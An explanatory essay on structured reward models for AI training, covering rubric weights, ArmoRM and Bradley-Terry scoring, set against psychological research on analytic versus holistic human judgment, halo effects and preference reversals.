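# Structured reward models and the psychology of evaluative judgment

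## What is a structured reward model, and what does it assume about human judgment?

A reward model scores an AI system's answers so that a developer can train another model to produce higher-scoring ones. Developers rely on reward models for answers such as essays and advice, which a program can't check the way it can run code or compare a sum with the right result. The usual reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs one number. A structured reward model first scores several attributes of the answer, such as correctness, completeness and clarity, then uses a rule to combine those scores into one verdict. The rule may be a weighted sum, a cutoff, or something the model has learned.

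People can also judge in both ways. A teacher can give an essay a single overall grade, which is a holistic judgment, or mark the argument, evidence and style separately and add up the marks, which is an analytic one. For analytic marking, teachers use a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with a weight for each. A survey of rubrics in AI, *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), traces the practice to educational assessment and psychometrics, where it was meant to curb the halo effect, the tendency of a general impression to influence the marks for particular qualities. Rubrics were therefore used to correct how people judge before anyone took them to describe it. Developers of structured reward models have adopted this corrective, and some also hope that it describes how people judge.

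### From comparisons to one number

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt (the user's question or instruction) and two answers, then marks the better answer. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (the training of language models on human judgments), describes scales that also record how strong the preference is, some with eight steps. Developers usually discard the strength and keep only which answer the annotator chose. The chosen answer need not be good, because the annotator may have picked the less wrong of two wrong answers.

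To get from choices to scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score *r*, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, either answer is equally likely to be chosen. If A leads by one point, it has a 73 percent chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises that to 88 percent. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to another answer's score.

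Lambert describes the training in *Reward Modeling*. The developer adds a small layer to a language model to convert its final internal state into one number, then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair of answers, training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one and grows as the rejected answer's relative score rises. After training, the model can score a single answer without a comparison.

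Even this scheme rests on assumptions about people. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points to a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that a single number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms. Annotators' preferences mostly do not, because they drift during the work, depend on context and framing, and can be circular. This is a problem for every reward model. Unlike a developer who fits one number to annotators' choices, a developer who builds the number from parts also takes, or seems to take, a position on how annotators arrived at those choices.

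### A score built from parts

The structured form is

$$\text{score}(x, y) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, g_k(x, y)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, g_k(x, y) the answer's score on attribute *k*, and w_k(x) the weight of that attribute, that is, how much a one-point change in it changes the total. The weights may vary with the prompt. They do not vary with the answer.

Suppose there are two answers to the same prompt. Answer A is accurate but incomplete, and Answer B is complete but contains some mistakes.

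| | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Answer B | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

With the first set of weights, A wins by 0.1: its three-point lead in correctness adds 1.5, while its deficits in completeness and clarity subtract 1.2 and 0.2. If a tenth of the total weight moves from correctness to completeness, B wins by 0.6, although neither answer has changed. With clarity's weight fixed at 0.2, the two answers tie at a correctness weight of about 0.486, so a shift of less than 0.015 is enough to reverse the order. Applying the Bradley-Terry formula directly to the totals gives A a predicted win rate of 52 percent with the first weights and 35 percent with the second. These two answers are close, but when one answer is better on every attribute, no set of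 positive weights can reverse the order.

A criterion's stated weight in a rubric may differ from its actual influence on the ranking. Suppose a scorer gives 9 for correctness to answers that pass and 3 to answers that fail, but gives 7 and 6 for clarity. If the two criteria have equal stated weights, correctness has six times the influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between the average scores of passing and failing answers a criterion's "reward gain", and shows that the criterion's real influence is its stated weight multiplied by its gain. Rescaling the scores to make all the gains equal worsened the rankings, even when the rescaling used the true labels. With the language model Mistral-7B supplying the scores, the share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on one dataset and from 14.9 to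 12.4 percent on another, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion. Anyone who wants to compare a model's priorities with a person's therefore has to measure the model's priorities first, rather than read them off its rubric.

### Three designs

The simplest design is a rubric with fixed weights. Before training, an expert or a language model writes the criteria and gives each a weight. During training, an AI judge (a language model prompted or trained to evaluate answers) scores each new answer on each criterion. A program then computes the weighted sum of the scores and often divides it by the sum of the weights. Liu, Jin and colleagues explain in *The Rules of the Game* that this division keeps totals comparable between rubrics of different lengths.

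Systems differ in how they set weights and scores. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model sees the prompt and seven answers ranked from best to worst, then writes three to five criteria with whole-number weights from 1 to 5, which stay the same throughout training. In *Focal Reward* (2026), GPT-4o divides a total weight of one among the criteria for each question, and the researchers either keep those weights or let the training procedure adjust them. The judge in *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for long research reports, awards 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item. "Fixed" weights here are weights that do not change during training, though they can differ from one question to the next. A language model, not a person, sets the initial weights in both *RankBuffer* and *Focal Reward*. According to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, many developers have no evidence from which to set weights and count every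 criterion equally. Equal weighting is also a choice of weights, and in the example it gives A 6.7 and B 7.3.

Other developers have a model learn the weights. A historical example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) presented in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They thought fixed weights were too rigid because safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily draw out a dangerous answer, but much less when the prompt asks for help with mathematics.

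1. A language model of 8 billion parameters, Llama-3 8B, reads the prompt and the answer and turns them into a long string of numbers, its internal representation of the text.
2. A linear layer converts that representation into 19 attribute scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The researchers fitted this layer to ratings from eight datasets, all of which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
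3. A correction subtracts from each attribute score a multiple of the verbosity score, just large enough to remove the correlation between the two on a reference dataset. Without it, long answers would have profited under nearly every heading.
4. A small network, the gating layer, reads the representation of the prompt alone and returns 19 weights, none of them negative, which sum to one. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected attribute scores.

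To train the gating layer, the researchers froze the rest of the model and applied the Bradley-Terry loss to ten datasets of paired answers. This training found the weights that best reconciled the attribute scores with annotators' overall choices; no annotator stated a weight. On RewardBench, a test in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the one-number model whose language model it reused. The gains were largest on reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult chat (76.8 against 65.1), but it did slightly worse on ordinary chat. ArmoRM also had additional training on detailed ratings, so the gains cannot all be attributed to its structure.

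ArmoRM is old by the standards of the field, but researchers still study it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the internals of reward models, treats it as the stress test because its priorities change with the prompt and no single direction in its internal space represents "better". Later work also builds on the idea of learned weights. *VRM* (2026) treats the weights as a hidden quantity to infer for each prompt, and uses the preferred answer's attribute scores as evidence, arguing that they implicitly contain the expert's weights. This is a bold inference, as the earlier example shows. If someone picks A over B, A's 9 for correctness does suggest that correctness counted. But if B had also scored 9, the procedure would infer the same thing from A's score, even though correctness could not have decided the choice.

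Finally, the AI judge can do the combining itself. It receives the prompt, the answer and the whole list of criteria and returns one verdict. Liu and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. Lambert reproduces an influential early prompt that instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then name the winner or declare a tie. None of the six qualities gets a score or a weight. Strictly speaking, this is only partly a structured reward model, because the criteria are explicit but nobody can inspect how the judge combines them.

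All three designs are in use in 2026. Fan and colleagues report that adding or averaging the scores is the default in research on rubrics, and work such as *VRM* still uses learned weights. According to the technical report on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced conventional one-number reward models with rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. The same network produces the answers and judges them. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) also name Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as systems whose developers build rubric-like criteria into training. They add that companies often document these practices only in part, so outsiders can seldom tell how such a system gets from its criteria to a verdict.

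### What the designs take for granted

At least five things must be true of people for the weighted sum to represent how they judge answers, and not just how a developer would like answers to be judged.

1. They can judge the attributes separately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, go to some lengths to secure this for AI judges: each criterion goes to the judge in a call of its own, so that the verdict on one cannot leak into the next. A human annotator has no such partition. And the ratings behind ArmoRM give some reason for doubt, since most of the attributes correlated strongly with verbosity.

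2. Scoring the attributes leaves the preference unchanged. The alternative is that people construct a preference while they answer, and that the elicitation format (a rating, a choice between two answers, a list of reasons) helps to shape it. ArmoRM joins attribute ratings to overall choices, partly from different datasets, as if both expressed one underlying preference. Yet Wang and colleagues kept "helpfulness" from two datasets as two separate attributes, because different judges had rated it by different rubrics. In one dataset the judges were about 200 people in the United States; in the other the judge was GPT-4.

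3. The weights are stable. A gating layer allows them to change with the prompt, but for a given prompt they must stay put, whichever answers are on the table and however the question is put. Learning depends on this as well. A single choice of A over B reveals only that the correctness weight exceeds 0.486 (if clarity has 0.2). To narrow the range one needs many more choices, and they narrow it only if the same weights lie behind all of them.

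4. People can name what they weigh. Someone has to write the list. When an expert writes it, the expert must know which qualities drive the judgment; when a language model infers it from ranked answers, as in *RankBuffer*, the model must find them, and a plausible list is not yet the right one.

5. The combination rule resembles theirs. In a weighted sum every weakness has its price: with the first set of weights, one point of correctness is worth one and two thirds points of completeness. Someone who refuses any answer with a score below 6 would throw out A at once, whatever its correctness, and someone who insists on at least 7 for correctness would throw out B. No weights enter into either decision. Some developers do build in rules of this sort, for instance by giving a reward only if an answer meets every criterion.

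The weighted sum fits people's judgments very well in one setting, grading by a rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch took the marks that teaching assistants had given to 1,240 student answers in college chemistry and inferred the weights of the grading criteria. For three of the four exam questions, a weighted sum accounted for at least 98.5 percent of the variation in the marks, with weights close to whole numbers. Because the assistants were given a rubric, the result shows that people can follow such a scheme, but not whether they judge that way without a rubric.

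The three designs depend on these assumptions to different degrees. A rubric with fixed weights needs all five. With ArmoRM's gating layer, people don't have to state their weights, but someone must still choose the 19 attributes, and the weighted sum is as strict as any other. An AI judge that gives a single verdict needs neither the fifth assumption nor stated weights, because it can combine the criteria in any way. However, nobody can check whether its way of combining them resembles a person's.

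### Two kinds of fidelity

A reward model can be faithful to people in two ways. Predictive fidelity is how well the model reproduces people's verdicts, including those on new kinds of cases. Process fidelity is how closely the model's internal steps match the steps people take to reach those verdicts.

A model can predict a reader's choices without reproducing how the reader makes them. Suppose a reader always chooses the more correct answer and considers other qualities only to break a tie. Given A and B, this reader chooses A, and so does a weighted sum with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But if one answer scores 7, 5, 5 and another scores 6, 9, 8, the weighted sum is higher for the second, at 7.3 to 6.0, while the reader still chooses the first. A mismatch in process may therefore stay hidden on familiar cases and cause wrong predictions on new ones, unless the new cases resemble the old.

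Designers of structured reward models have wanted the models to predict human judgments and to reach them by a similar process. They use high scores on tests like RewardBench to claim predictive fidelity. Wang and colleagues also hoped that people could look inside an interpretable reward model and verify that its decision process is similar to their own.

One of two rival views holds that imitating a staged process of judgment makes a reward model more faithful. On this view, people value answers for reasons that correspond to attributes, so a model that represents those attributes is more likely to track what people value than one that has only learned which answers tend to win, perhaps because they are long. If the model misjudges an answer, someone can find the part responsible and correct it. The weights may be rough and the list of attributes incomplete, but proponents regard these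 as measurement errors that better data will reduce.

The other answer is that the stages come from a folk theory of judgment, a common-sense account of how people evaluate things that may differ from how they actually do it. People name attributes when asked for their reasons and give numbers when asked for weights, but they may produce both only because they were asked. A model built on these responses then reproduces the folk theory, and its neat structure seems to confirm it. In the example, someone preferred A yesterday and prefers B today. On the first answer, they most likely saw a different kind of prompt or scored the attributes with some error. On the second, the reversal may be explained just by the change in question, from a choice yesterday to three ratings today.

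## Do people judge better part by part or as a whole?

The answer depends on what "better" means. Psychologists have compared analytic and holistic judgment by three standards: whether judges agree with one another, whether their judgments match an outside criterion (such as a job applicant's later performance or an expert ranking), and whether a judge's ratings match the same judge's choices on another occasion.

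A method can do well by one standard and badly by another. If all annotators like long answers, they will agree with one another and their ratings will predict their choices, yet a specialist who checks the same answers for mistakes may rank them differently. Agreement between judges is also hard to interpret. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) treats part of the disagreement between assessors as systematic, because some are more severe than others and some give more weight to particular attributes of the work. A method that makes assessors agree more may do so by removing random error or by suppressing real differences in what they value.

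### Ratings of talks, colleges and job applicants

The US National Institutes of Health once refused to have reviewers score grant proposals criterion by criterion, because nobody had compared that method with overall ratings on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) made the comparison with talks and posters. Some participants gave each talk one overall rating, and others rated it on five criteria. In four of six convention sessions, the people who rated by criteria agreed more with each other, and the difference was statistically significant in three of those four. People who rated posters by criteria also agreed more, but the difference was not significant.

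Some of this gain may come from plain averaging. Adding up five ratings partly cancels their errors, so the total is steadier than a single rating even if the criteria don't improve the rater's insight. The criterion-based ratings also varied less than the overall ones in 35 of 43 sessions. That could reflect less noise, but it could equally mean that the raters found it harder to tell a good presentation from a poor one.

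Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, tested whether overall ratings or combined ratings of separate characteristics better matched people's own choices. Participants rated colleges overall, rated four characteristics of each college separately, assigned "importance points" to the characteristics, and chose between colleges in pairs. The researchers combined the separate ratings, with and without the importance points as weights, and the resulting rankings matched the paired choices better than the overall ratings did. In the second experiment, however, this held for a set of 10 colleges but not for a set of 60.

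Of the findings that favour judging part by part, this one is the most relevant to reward models, because developers also train them on choices between two options. It is unclear which half of the finding would apply to annotators, because they see only two answers at a time but work through a great many pairs.

The combined ratings also tracked the four characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did. This is unsurprising, because a sum of four ratings can hardly depend on anything except the four things rated, whereas an overall rating may reflect something else as well. Arkes and his co-authors suspected that people like overall ratings because they leave room for appealing criteria that ought not to count. In a third experiment, with job applicants, separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics. Participants in all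 three experiments still preferred to give overall ratings, perhaps because they wanted the latitude or felt that four characteristics left something out.

### Why a simple sum can beat an expert

Once someone has scored the parts, either a person or a formula can combine the scores. Psychologists have compared the two methods since Paul Meehl took up the question in 1954. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) call the method "clinical" when a person weighs the information informally and "mechanical" when a fixed procedure, such as an equation, combines it.

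Combining data mechanically, by a fixed rule, usually gives more accurate predictions than expert judgment, but the margin depends on the field. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found the mechanical method about 10 percent more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the two methods differed little or the expert did better. The gap is wider in hiring and admissions. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, found that predictions were much less accurate when people combined the data in their heads, even if they knew the job and the organisation well. Decision Science News reports that the mechanical method improved predictions of job performance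 by more than 50 percent.

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist and a co-author of the study of talks and posters, explained why the formula's weights need not be well chosen. In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that sums with random positive weights matched or outdid human judges, on average, in five settings. Experts tend to know which attributes matter and in which direction. As long as more of each attribute is better, any positive weights move the total in the right direction, and the exact weights matter little because good qualities tend to occur together. Suppose three attributes have the same spread across a pool of answers and each pair correlates at 0.5. Totals with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then correlate at 0.98 with totals that count all three equally. The formula's advantage over a person is consistency, since it applies the same weights to every case.

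Dawes's argument that the exact weights matter little applies across a whole pool, but not to a close pair such as Answers A and B in the first section. Reward models learn from pairs, so the argument only partly applies to them.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested how much consistency alone can improve predictions. They used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had scored each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared that rating with several mechanical ways of combining the same seven scores. The table shows how strongly each correlated with supervisors' later ratings of job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The figures for random weights are averages over 10,000 simulations.

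| | Company A | Company B, 1980–1988 | Company B, 1989–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Plain sum of the seven scores | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Random weights, the same for every candidate | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Random weights, once drawn and then kept, beat the psychologists in 77 percent of the simulations for Company A and in all of them for both Company B samples. In the middle column the psychologists did no better than weights that changed at random from one candidate to the next. (The last row is somewhat flattering, because Yu and Kuncel fitted the best weights to the same records on which they tested them.)

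To explain such results, psychologists use an equation known as the lens model:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1 - R_e^2)(1 - R_s^2)}$$

Here *r_a* is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between judgments and outcomes. *R_e* is how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcome, *G* is how closely the judge's weights match the best ones, and *R_s* is how consistently the judge applies them. *C* is whatever the judge correctly picks up that the weighted sum misses. If *R_e* is 0.40, *G* is 0.85 and *C* is zero, a perfectly consistent judge (*R_s* = 1) reaches an accuracy of 0.34, and a less consistent judge with the same weights (*R_s* = 0.5) reaches 0.17. These are close to the middle column's figures for fixed random weights and for the psychologists, respectively.

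*R_s* measures how well a weighted sum fits the person's judgments, so someone who always rejects candidates below a certain score will look inconsistent. If the cutoff is wise, a higher *C* makes up for the lower *R_s*. In the research that Yu and Kuncel cite, *C* tends to be very low, which leaves experts little room to improve on the sum.

The weighted sum therefore has strong support as an aid to judgment, but much less as a description of how people judge. The plain sum of the seven scores was more accurate than the psychologists, so they must have combined the scores differently. A reward model with a fixed combination rule might likewise predict some outcome more accurately than its annotators do, yet reflect their judgments less faithfully. For an essay or a piece of advice, there is often no later outcome, like a supervisor's rating, to show that departing from the annotators' judgments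 was an improvement.

Yu and Kuncel also mention a compromise from 1970, Lewis Goldberg's "model of man", which estimates a judge's own weights from past judgments and then applies them consistently. ArmoRM's gating layer similarly learns weights from annotators' choices. It keeps the annotators' priorities, as far as a weighted sum can express them, and discards their inconsistency.

### Holding back the verdict

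In MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, proposed the Mediating Assessments Protocol, a procedure for large business decisions that leaves the final decision to human judgment. The decision-makers first agree on a short list of attributes, usually six or seven. They then assess each attribute separately, from facts, and give it a percentile score, for instance "in the top 10 percent of comparable companies". They discuss the overall verdict only after scoring every attribute, and they reach it by judging the case as a whole, with the scores in front of them. Lovallo also recommends this order in Sydney Business Insights' *Making better decisions every time*.

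Kahneman said in an NZ Herald interview that the purpose of scoring the parts first is "basically to delay intuition". People quickly form an overall impression and then tend to suppress whatever conflicts with it. For example, a board that already likes an acquisition will rate the target's finances, management and culture favorably. If the board has to score each of these before it discusses the purchase, it is less likely to dismiss a weak score.

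Kahneman and Sibony acknowledged that they had little evidence on the protocol itself. Quantifiable evidence is very difficult to get because companies seldom make such decisions and the outcomes are hard to compare. They pointed to encouraging anecdotes and to research on hiring, where structured interviews do better than free conversation. Kahneman had introduced such an interview in the Israeli army in the 1950s, and the average of six separate scores predicted a recruit's success much better than the interviewers' loose impressions had. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Daniel Kahneman* (2022), he still relied on the analogy with structured interviews to explain why he expected the protocol to help.

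Yu and Kuncel's records allow a rough check on the protocol's last step, because the psychologists scored each candidate on seven parts and then gave an overall verdict. That verdict predicted about as well as the plain sum of the scores at Company A and clearly worse at Company B. The comparison is not quite fair to the protocol, because the psychologists may well have formed an impression of each candidate before scoring anything, which the protocol tries to prevent. An overall verdict can also be useful even when it is less accurate than the sum. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015), which covers 39 studies, found that assessors' overall recommendations were useful predictors.

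### When attention to the parts does harm

Listing and rating the parts can also make a judgment worse. The best-known evidence is Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991). In their first study, 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Before rating, some wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while a control group wrote about their choice of university major. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks report in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* that the control group's ratings correlated at 0.55 with those of trained experts, compared with only 0.11 for the students who had given reasons.

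The second study comes closer to what a structured reward model does. Among 243 students choosing college courses, some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. Wilson and Schooler explain the two results separately. People who search for reasons may settle on ones that are easy to put into words, such as a jam's chunkiness, and then give those reasons too much weight. People who rate many attributes find something good and something bad in every option, so the options come to look more alike.

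That second effect can do harm even if it does not change the order of the options. If a two-point lead shrinks to half a point, the better answer's win rate under the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 88 to 62 percent, and chance decides many more of the comparisons. The smaller spread of ratings in the study of talks and posters would fit this account. Arkes and his co-authors found sharper distinctions with job applicants, but these were between relevant and irrelevant characteristics, not between applicants, so they do not contradict it.

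Newell and Shanks think people have concluded more from the jam study than it supports. When students gave reasons, such as liking a jam's fruitiness, their ratings matched those reasons, though they may simply have wanted to look consistent. Most of them also tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have fallen back on whatever they could still remember and describe. In an early version of the experiment, students who gave their reasons straight after each jam agreed with the experts more, but there were only five of them, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

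These objections apply only to the jam study, but another problem affects both the jam and course studies. Wilson and Schooler used experts as the standard, and it is not obvious that a student who prefers a jam the experts dislike has made a mistake. In matters of taste, low agreement with experts shows that the judgment changed, but not that it got worse. The student's own later choices would be a better guide to whether it did.

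McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found a limit to the effect. They had people reason explicitly about two tasks and measured the quality of the answers objectively. The reasoning made judgments worse on an "intuitive" task, which supports Wilson and Schooler's finding with different material, but better on an "analytic" one. If this division holds generally, no single format suits every kind of AI answer. An annotator should probably check a proof part by part, but might do better without a list of criteria when judging whether a poem is moving.

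People often confuse the effect of giving reasons with the bolder claim that people make better complex decisions when they stop thinking about them and decide unconsciously. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that 60 percent of participants picked the best of four cars after being distracted, compared with 25 percent after deliberating. Others could not reproduce the advantage. In *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?*, Calvillo and Penaloza (2009) gave students twelve attributes for each car. Of the 20 students who worked on other problems before choosing, 16 picked the best car, as did 18 of the 20 who thought the decision over. Newell and Shanks describe a later experiment with almost 400 participants that found no benefit from distraction under any of the conditions tested.

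Those failures count against unconscious deliberation, but they have little bearing on whether writing down reasons or rating attributes distorts a judgment. Wilson and Schooler attribute that distortion to a shift of attention towards the wrong features, which requires no unconscious calculation. One result from the car experiments favours judging by parts. Most participants chose the car with the highest total by their own importance ratings, whether they had deliberated, decided at once or been busy with anagrams. But those cars were presented as lists of attributes, whereas an essay is presented as a whole and someone has to divide it into parts.

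The education researcher Royce Sadler doubts that anyone can list in advance everything that might make a complex work good. Teachers sometimes read a piece that meets every criterion and is still mediocre, or one that scores modestly on the criteria and is plainly excellent. Sadler blames the criteria for these mismatches, not the teacher, because any list is incomplete, its criteria overlap, and the quality that matters most in a particular piece may become apparent only in the reading. He thinks the teacher should judge the work as a whole and then explain the verdict with whichever criteria proved relevant.

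This is a strong objection to a fixed list such as ArmoRM's 19 attributes, and a weaker one to rubrics that a developer writes afresh for each question. In lens model terms, Sadler believes that *C* is large for complex work, meaning that good judges see something that the sum leaves out. Personnel psychologists found *C* to be small, but they could check judgments against job performance. Essays usually have no comparable outcome to check against, so it is hard to tell whether a reader has seen something that the sum leaves out or has been swayed by the appealing but illegitimate criteria that worried Arkes and his co-authors.

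### How the overall impression and the part scores affect each other

Scores for different parts often don't measure separate qualities. Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after noticing that officers who thought well of a soldier rated him highly on nearly everything. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) describes it as a persistent error that threatens the validity and fairness of human ratings, and studies it using the time raters take. The word "illusory" distinguishes this error from cases where qualities really do go together. A student who organises an essay well may also choose words well, so a high correlation between the two marks does not by itself prove a halo effect.

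Adding up more parts does not remove it. Suppose a judge's score for attribute *k* is

$$g_k = t_k + H + e_k$$

where *t_k* is the score the judge would have given to that attribute in isolation, *H* is the push from the overall impression, and *e_k* is random error. With weights that sum to one, the total is

$$\sum_k w_k t_k + H + \sum_k w_k e_k$$

If five attributes have equal weights and their errors are independent and equally large, averaging the ratings cuts the error variance to a fifth, but it does not reduce the shared term *H*. Someone who likes an answer at first sight can therefore rate five attributes separately and still reach much the same verdict, with a separate rating for each attribute that appears to explain it.

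The order of scoring also affects the scores. In *The Effect of Scoring Order* (Singer and LeMahieu, 2011), experienced teachers scored 257 school essays on a six-point scale. One group gave an overall score and then scored six qualities, another scored the qualities first, a third gave only the overall score, and a fourth scored only the qualities. The overall score averaged 3.00 when it came after the qualities, 2.77 when it came first, and 2.79 when it was the only score. Scores for the qualities were also higher when teachers began with them, though scores for spelling, punctuation and other conventions hardly changed. Ideas, for example, averaged 3.22 when teachers began with the qualities, 2.89 when they began with the overall score, and 2.88 when they scored only the qualities.

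Singer and LeMahieu think that teachers look for evidence that an essay has reached a certain level, and that scoring six qualities gives them six chances to find it. Teachers who thought aloud while marking described giving borderline essays the benefit of the doubt. They have less room to be generous about spelling errors, which would explain the exception. But only six teachers scored the parts first, and the analysis used essays rather than teachers as its units. Six slightly lenient markers could have produced much of the difference, although they would probably have been somewhat lenient about spelling too.

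A similar experiment with customers used a written review instead of part scores. In *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a good or a bad restaurant meal and either rate it before writing about it or write first. In their second experiment, with 232 participants, ratings were less extreme when people wrote first. Good meals averaged 4.31 out of 5 when people wrote first and 4.76 when they rated first, while bad meals averaged 2.01 and 1.69 respectively. Their first experiment shows the same pattern but contains a reporting error. They give a standard deviation of 0.92 for an average of 4.86 on a five-point scale, but the highest possible value is about 0.74. They also found more extreme ratings on Yelp, where users rate first, than on Letterboxd, where they write first, but people use Yelp for restaurants and Letterboxd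 for films, so the order is only one possible cause.

At first sight the two experiments conflict, since detail raised the scores of essays and lowered those of good meals. Yet most of the essays were weak. Their average lay well below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so a pull towards the middle would have raised it, just as it raised the ratings of bad meals. This would agree with Wilson and Schooler's claim that close attention to attributes makes options look more alike. General leniency would have raised the average too, and averages alone can't distinguish the two. For a developer who collects both part scores and overall scores from the same annotators, the practical lesson is in any case to ask for the overall score first. Even that protects only one side, because the overall impression is then fresh in the annotator's mind when the part scores begin. (Whether a change of format also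 changes the weights that people give to attributes is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

A more thorough remedy is to give the parts to different people. Someone who sees only the applicants' grades can't be swayed by a charming letter. In *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, Wang, Baharav and colleagues found a further advantage. A reviewer who handles one attribute sees it in many more applicants and so learns what is normal. The researchers showed people numbers between 0 and 300 and asked them to place each in one of five bands according to where it fell in the whole pool. People who saw 20 numbers had an average error of 0.84, against 1.14 for those who saw 5. In the 20-number group, the error fell from 0.95 on the first page to 0.74 on the fourth. Judging numbers is very different from judging essays, though. Separation is easy to arrange with AI judges, but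 its benefits are uneven. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judging smaller pieces of work helped them find errors, while scoring each rubric dimension separately did not always help.

Separation also has drawbacks. Reviewers who read whole applications can stop early when the first attribute is poor. In simulations by the same researchers, this saved a good deal of work with little loss of accuracy when the attributes were highly correlated. Reviewers who each see one attribute can't do this. And if an application's merit lies in how its parts fit together, as Sadler would expect of complex work, they can't see it because they never read the complete application.

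## Do people's weights stay the same when the question changes?

Moving a tenth of the total weight from correctness to completeness was enough to make Answer B beat Answer A. One person's weights can shift that much on a single prompt just because the question takes a different form.

Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should put the options in the same order. In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic concluded that this assumption often fails because people construct their preferences while they answer. He borrows an image of three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, one calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic agrees with the third, at least for decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing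 a job or a surgical treatment. A developer who treats annotators' inconsistency as noise around a true score is taking the first umpire's view.

To explain how this happens, Slovic relies on John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who describe an "adaptive decision maker". Such a person has no complete list of preferences to consult, and picks a strategy to suit the task. One strategy is to start from a convenient number and adjust it; another is to go by the most important attribute and ignore the rest. Time pressure, the complexity of the options and the form of the answer all affect which strategy people use, and each strategy gives the attributes a different influence. A weighted sum can allow for this only if its weights depend on the task *t* (choosing, rating, pricing) as well as on the attribute:

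$$\text{score}_t(y) = \sum_k w_k^{(t)}\, g_k(y)$$

ArmoRM's gating layer, which reads only the prompt, has no information about *t*.

### Choosing and pricing

Gambles show the effect clearly because they have few attributes, and an experimenter can state each one exactly. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, and the long shot had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them priced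 the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Carelessness would also produce reversals, but in both directions. In 42.5 percent of cases a student chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, while the opposite happened in only 3.1 percent. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain the reversals, using a model in which a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, and slips at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. To fit the students' answers, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to equal 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25, so slips alone can't account for the reversals.

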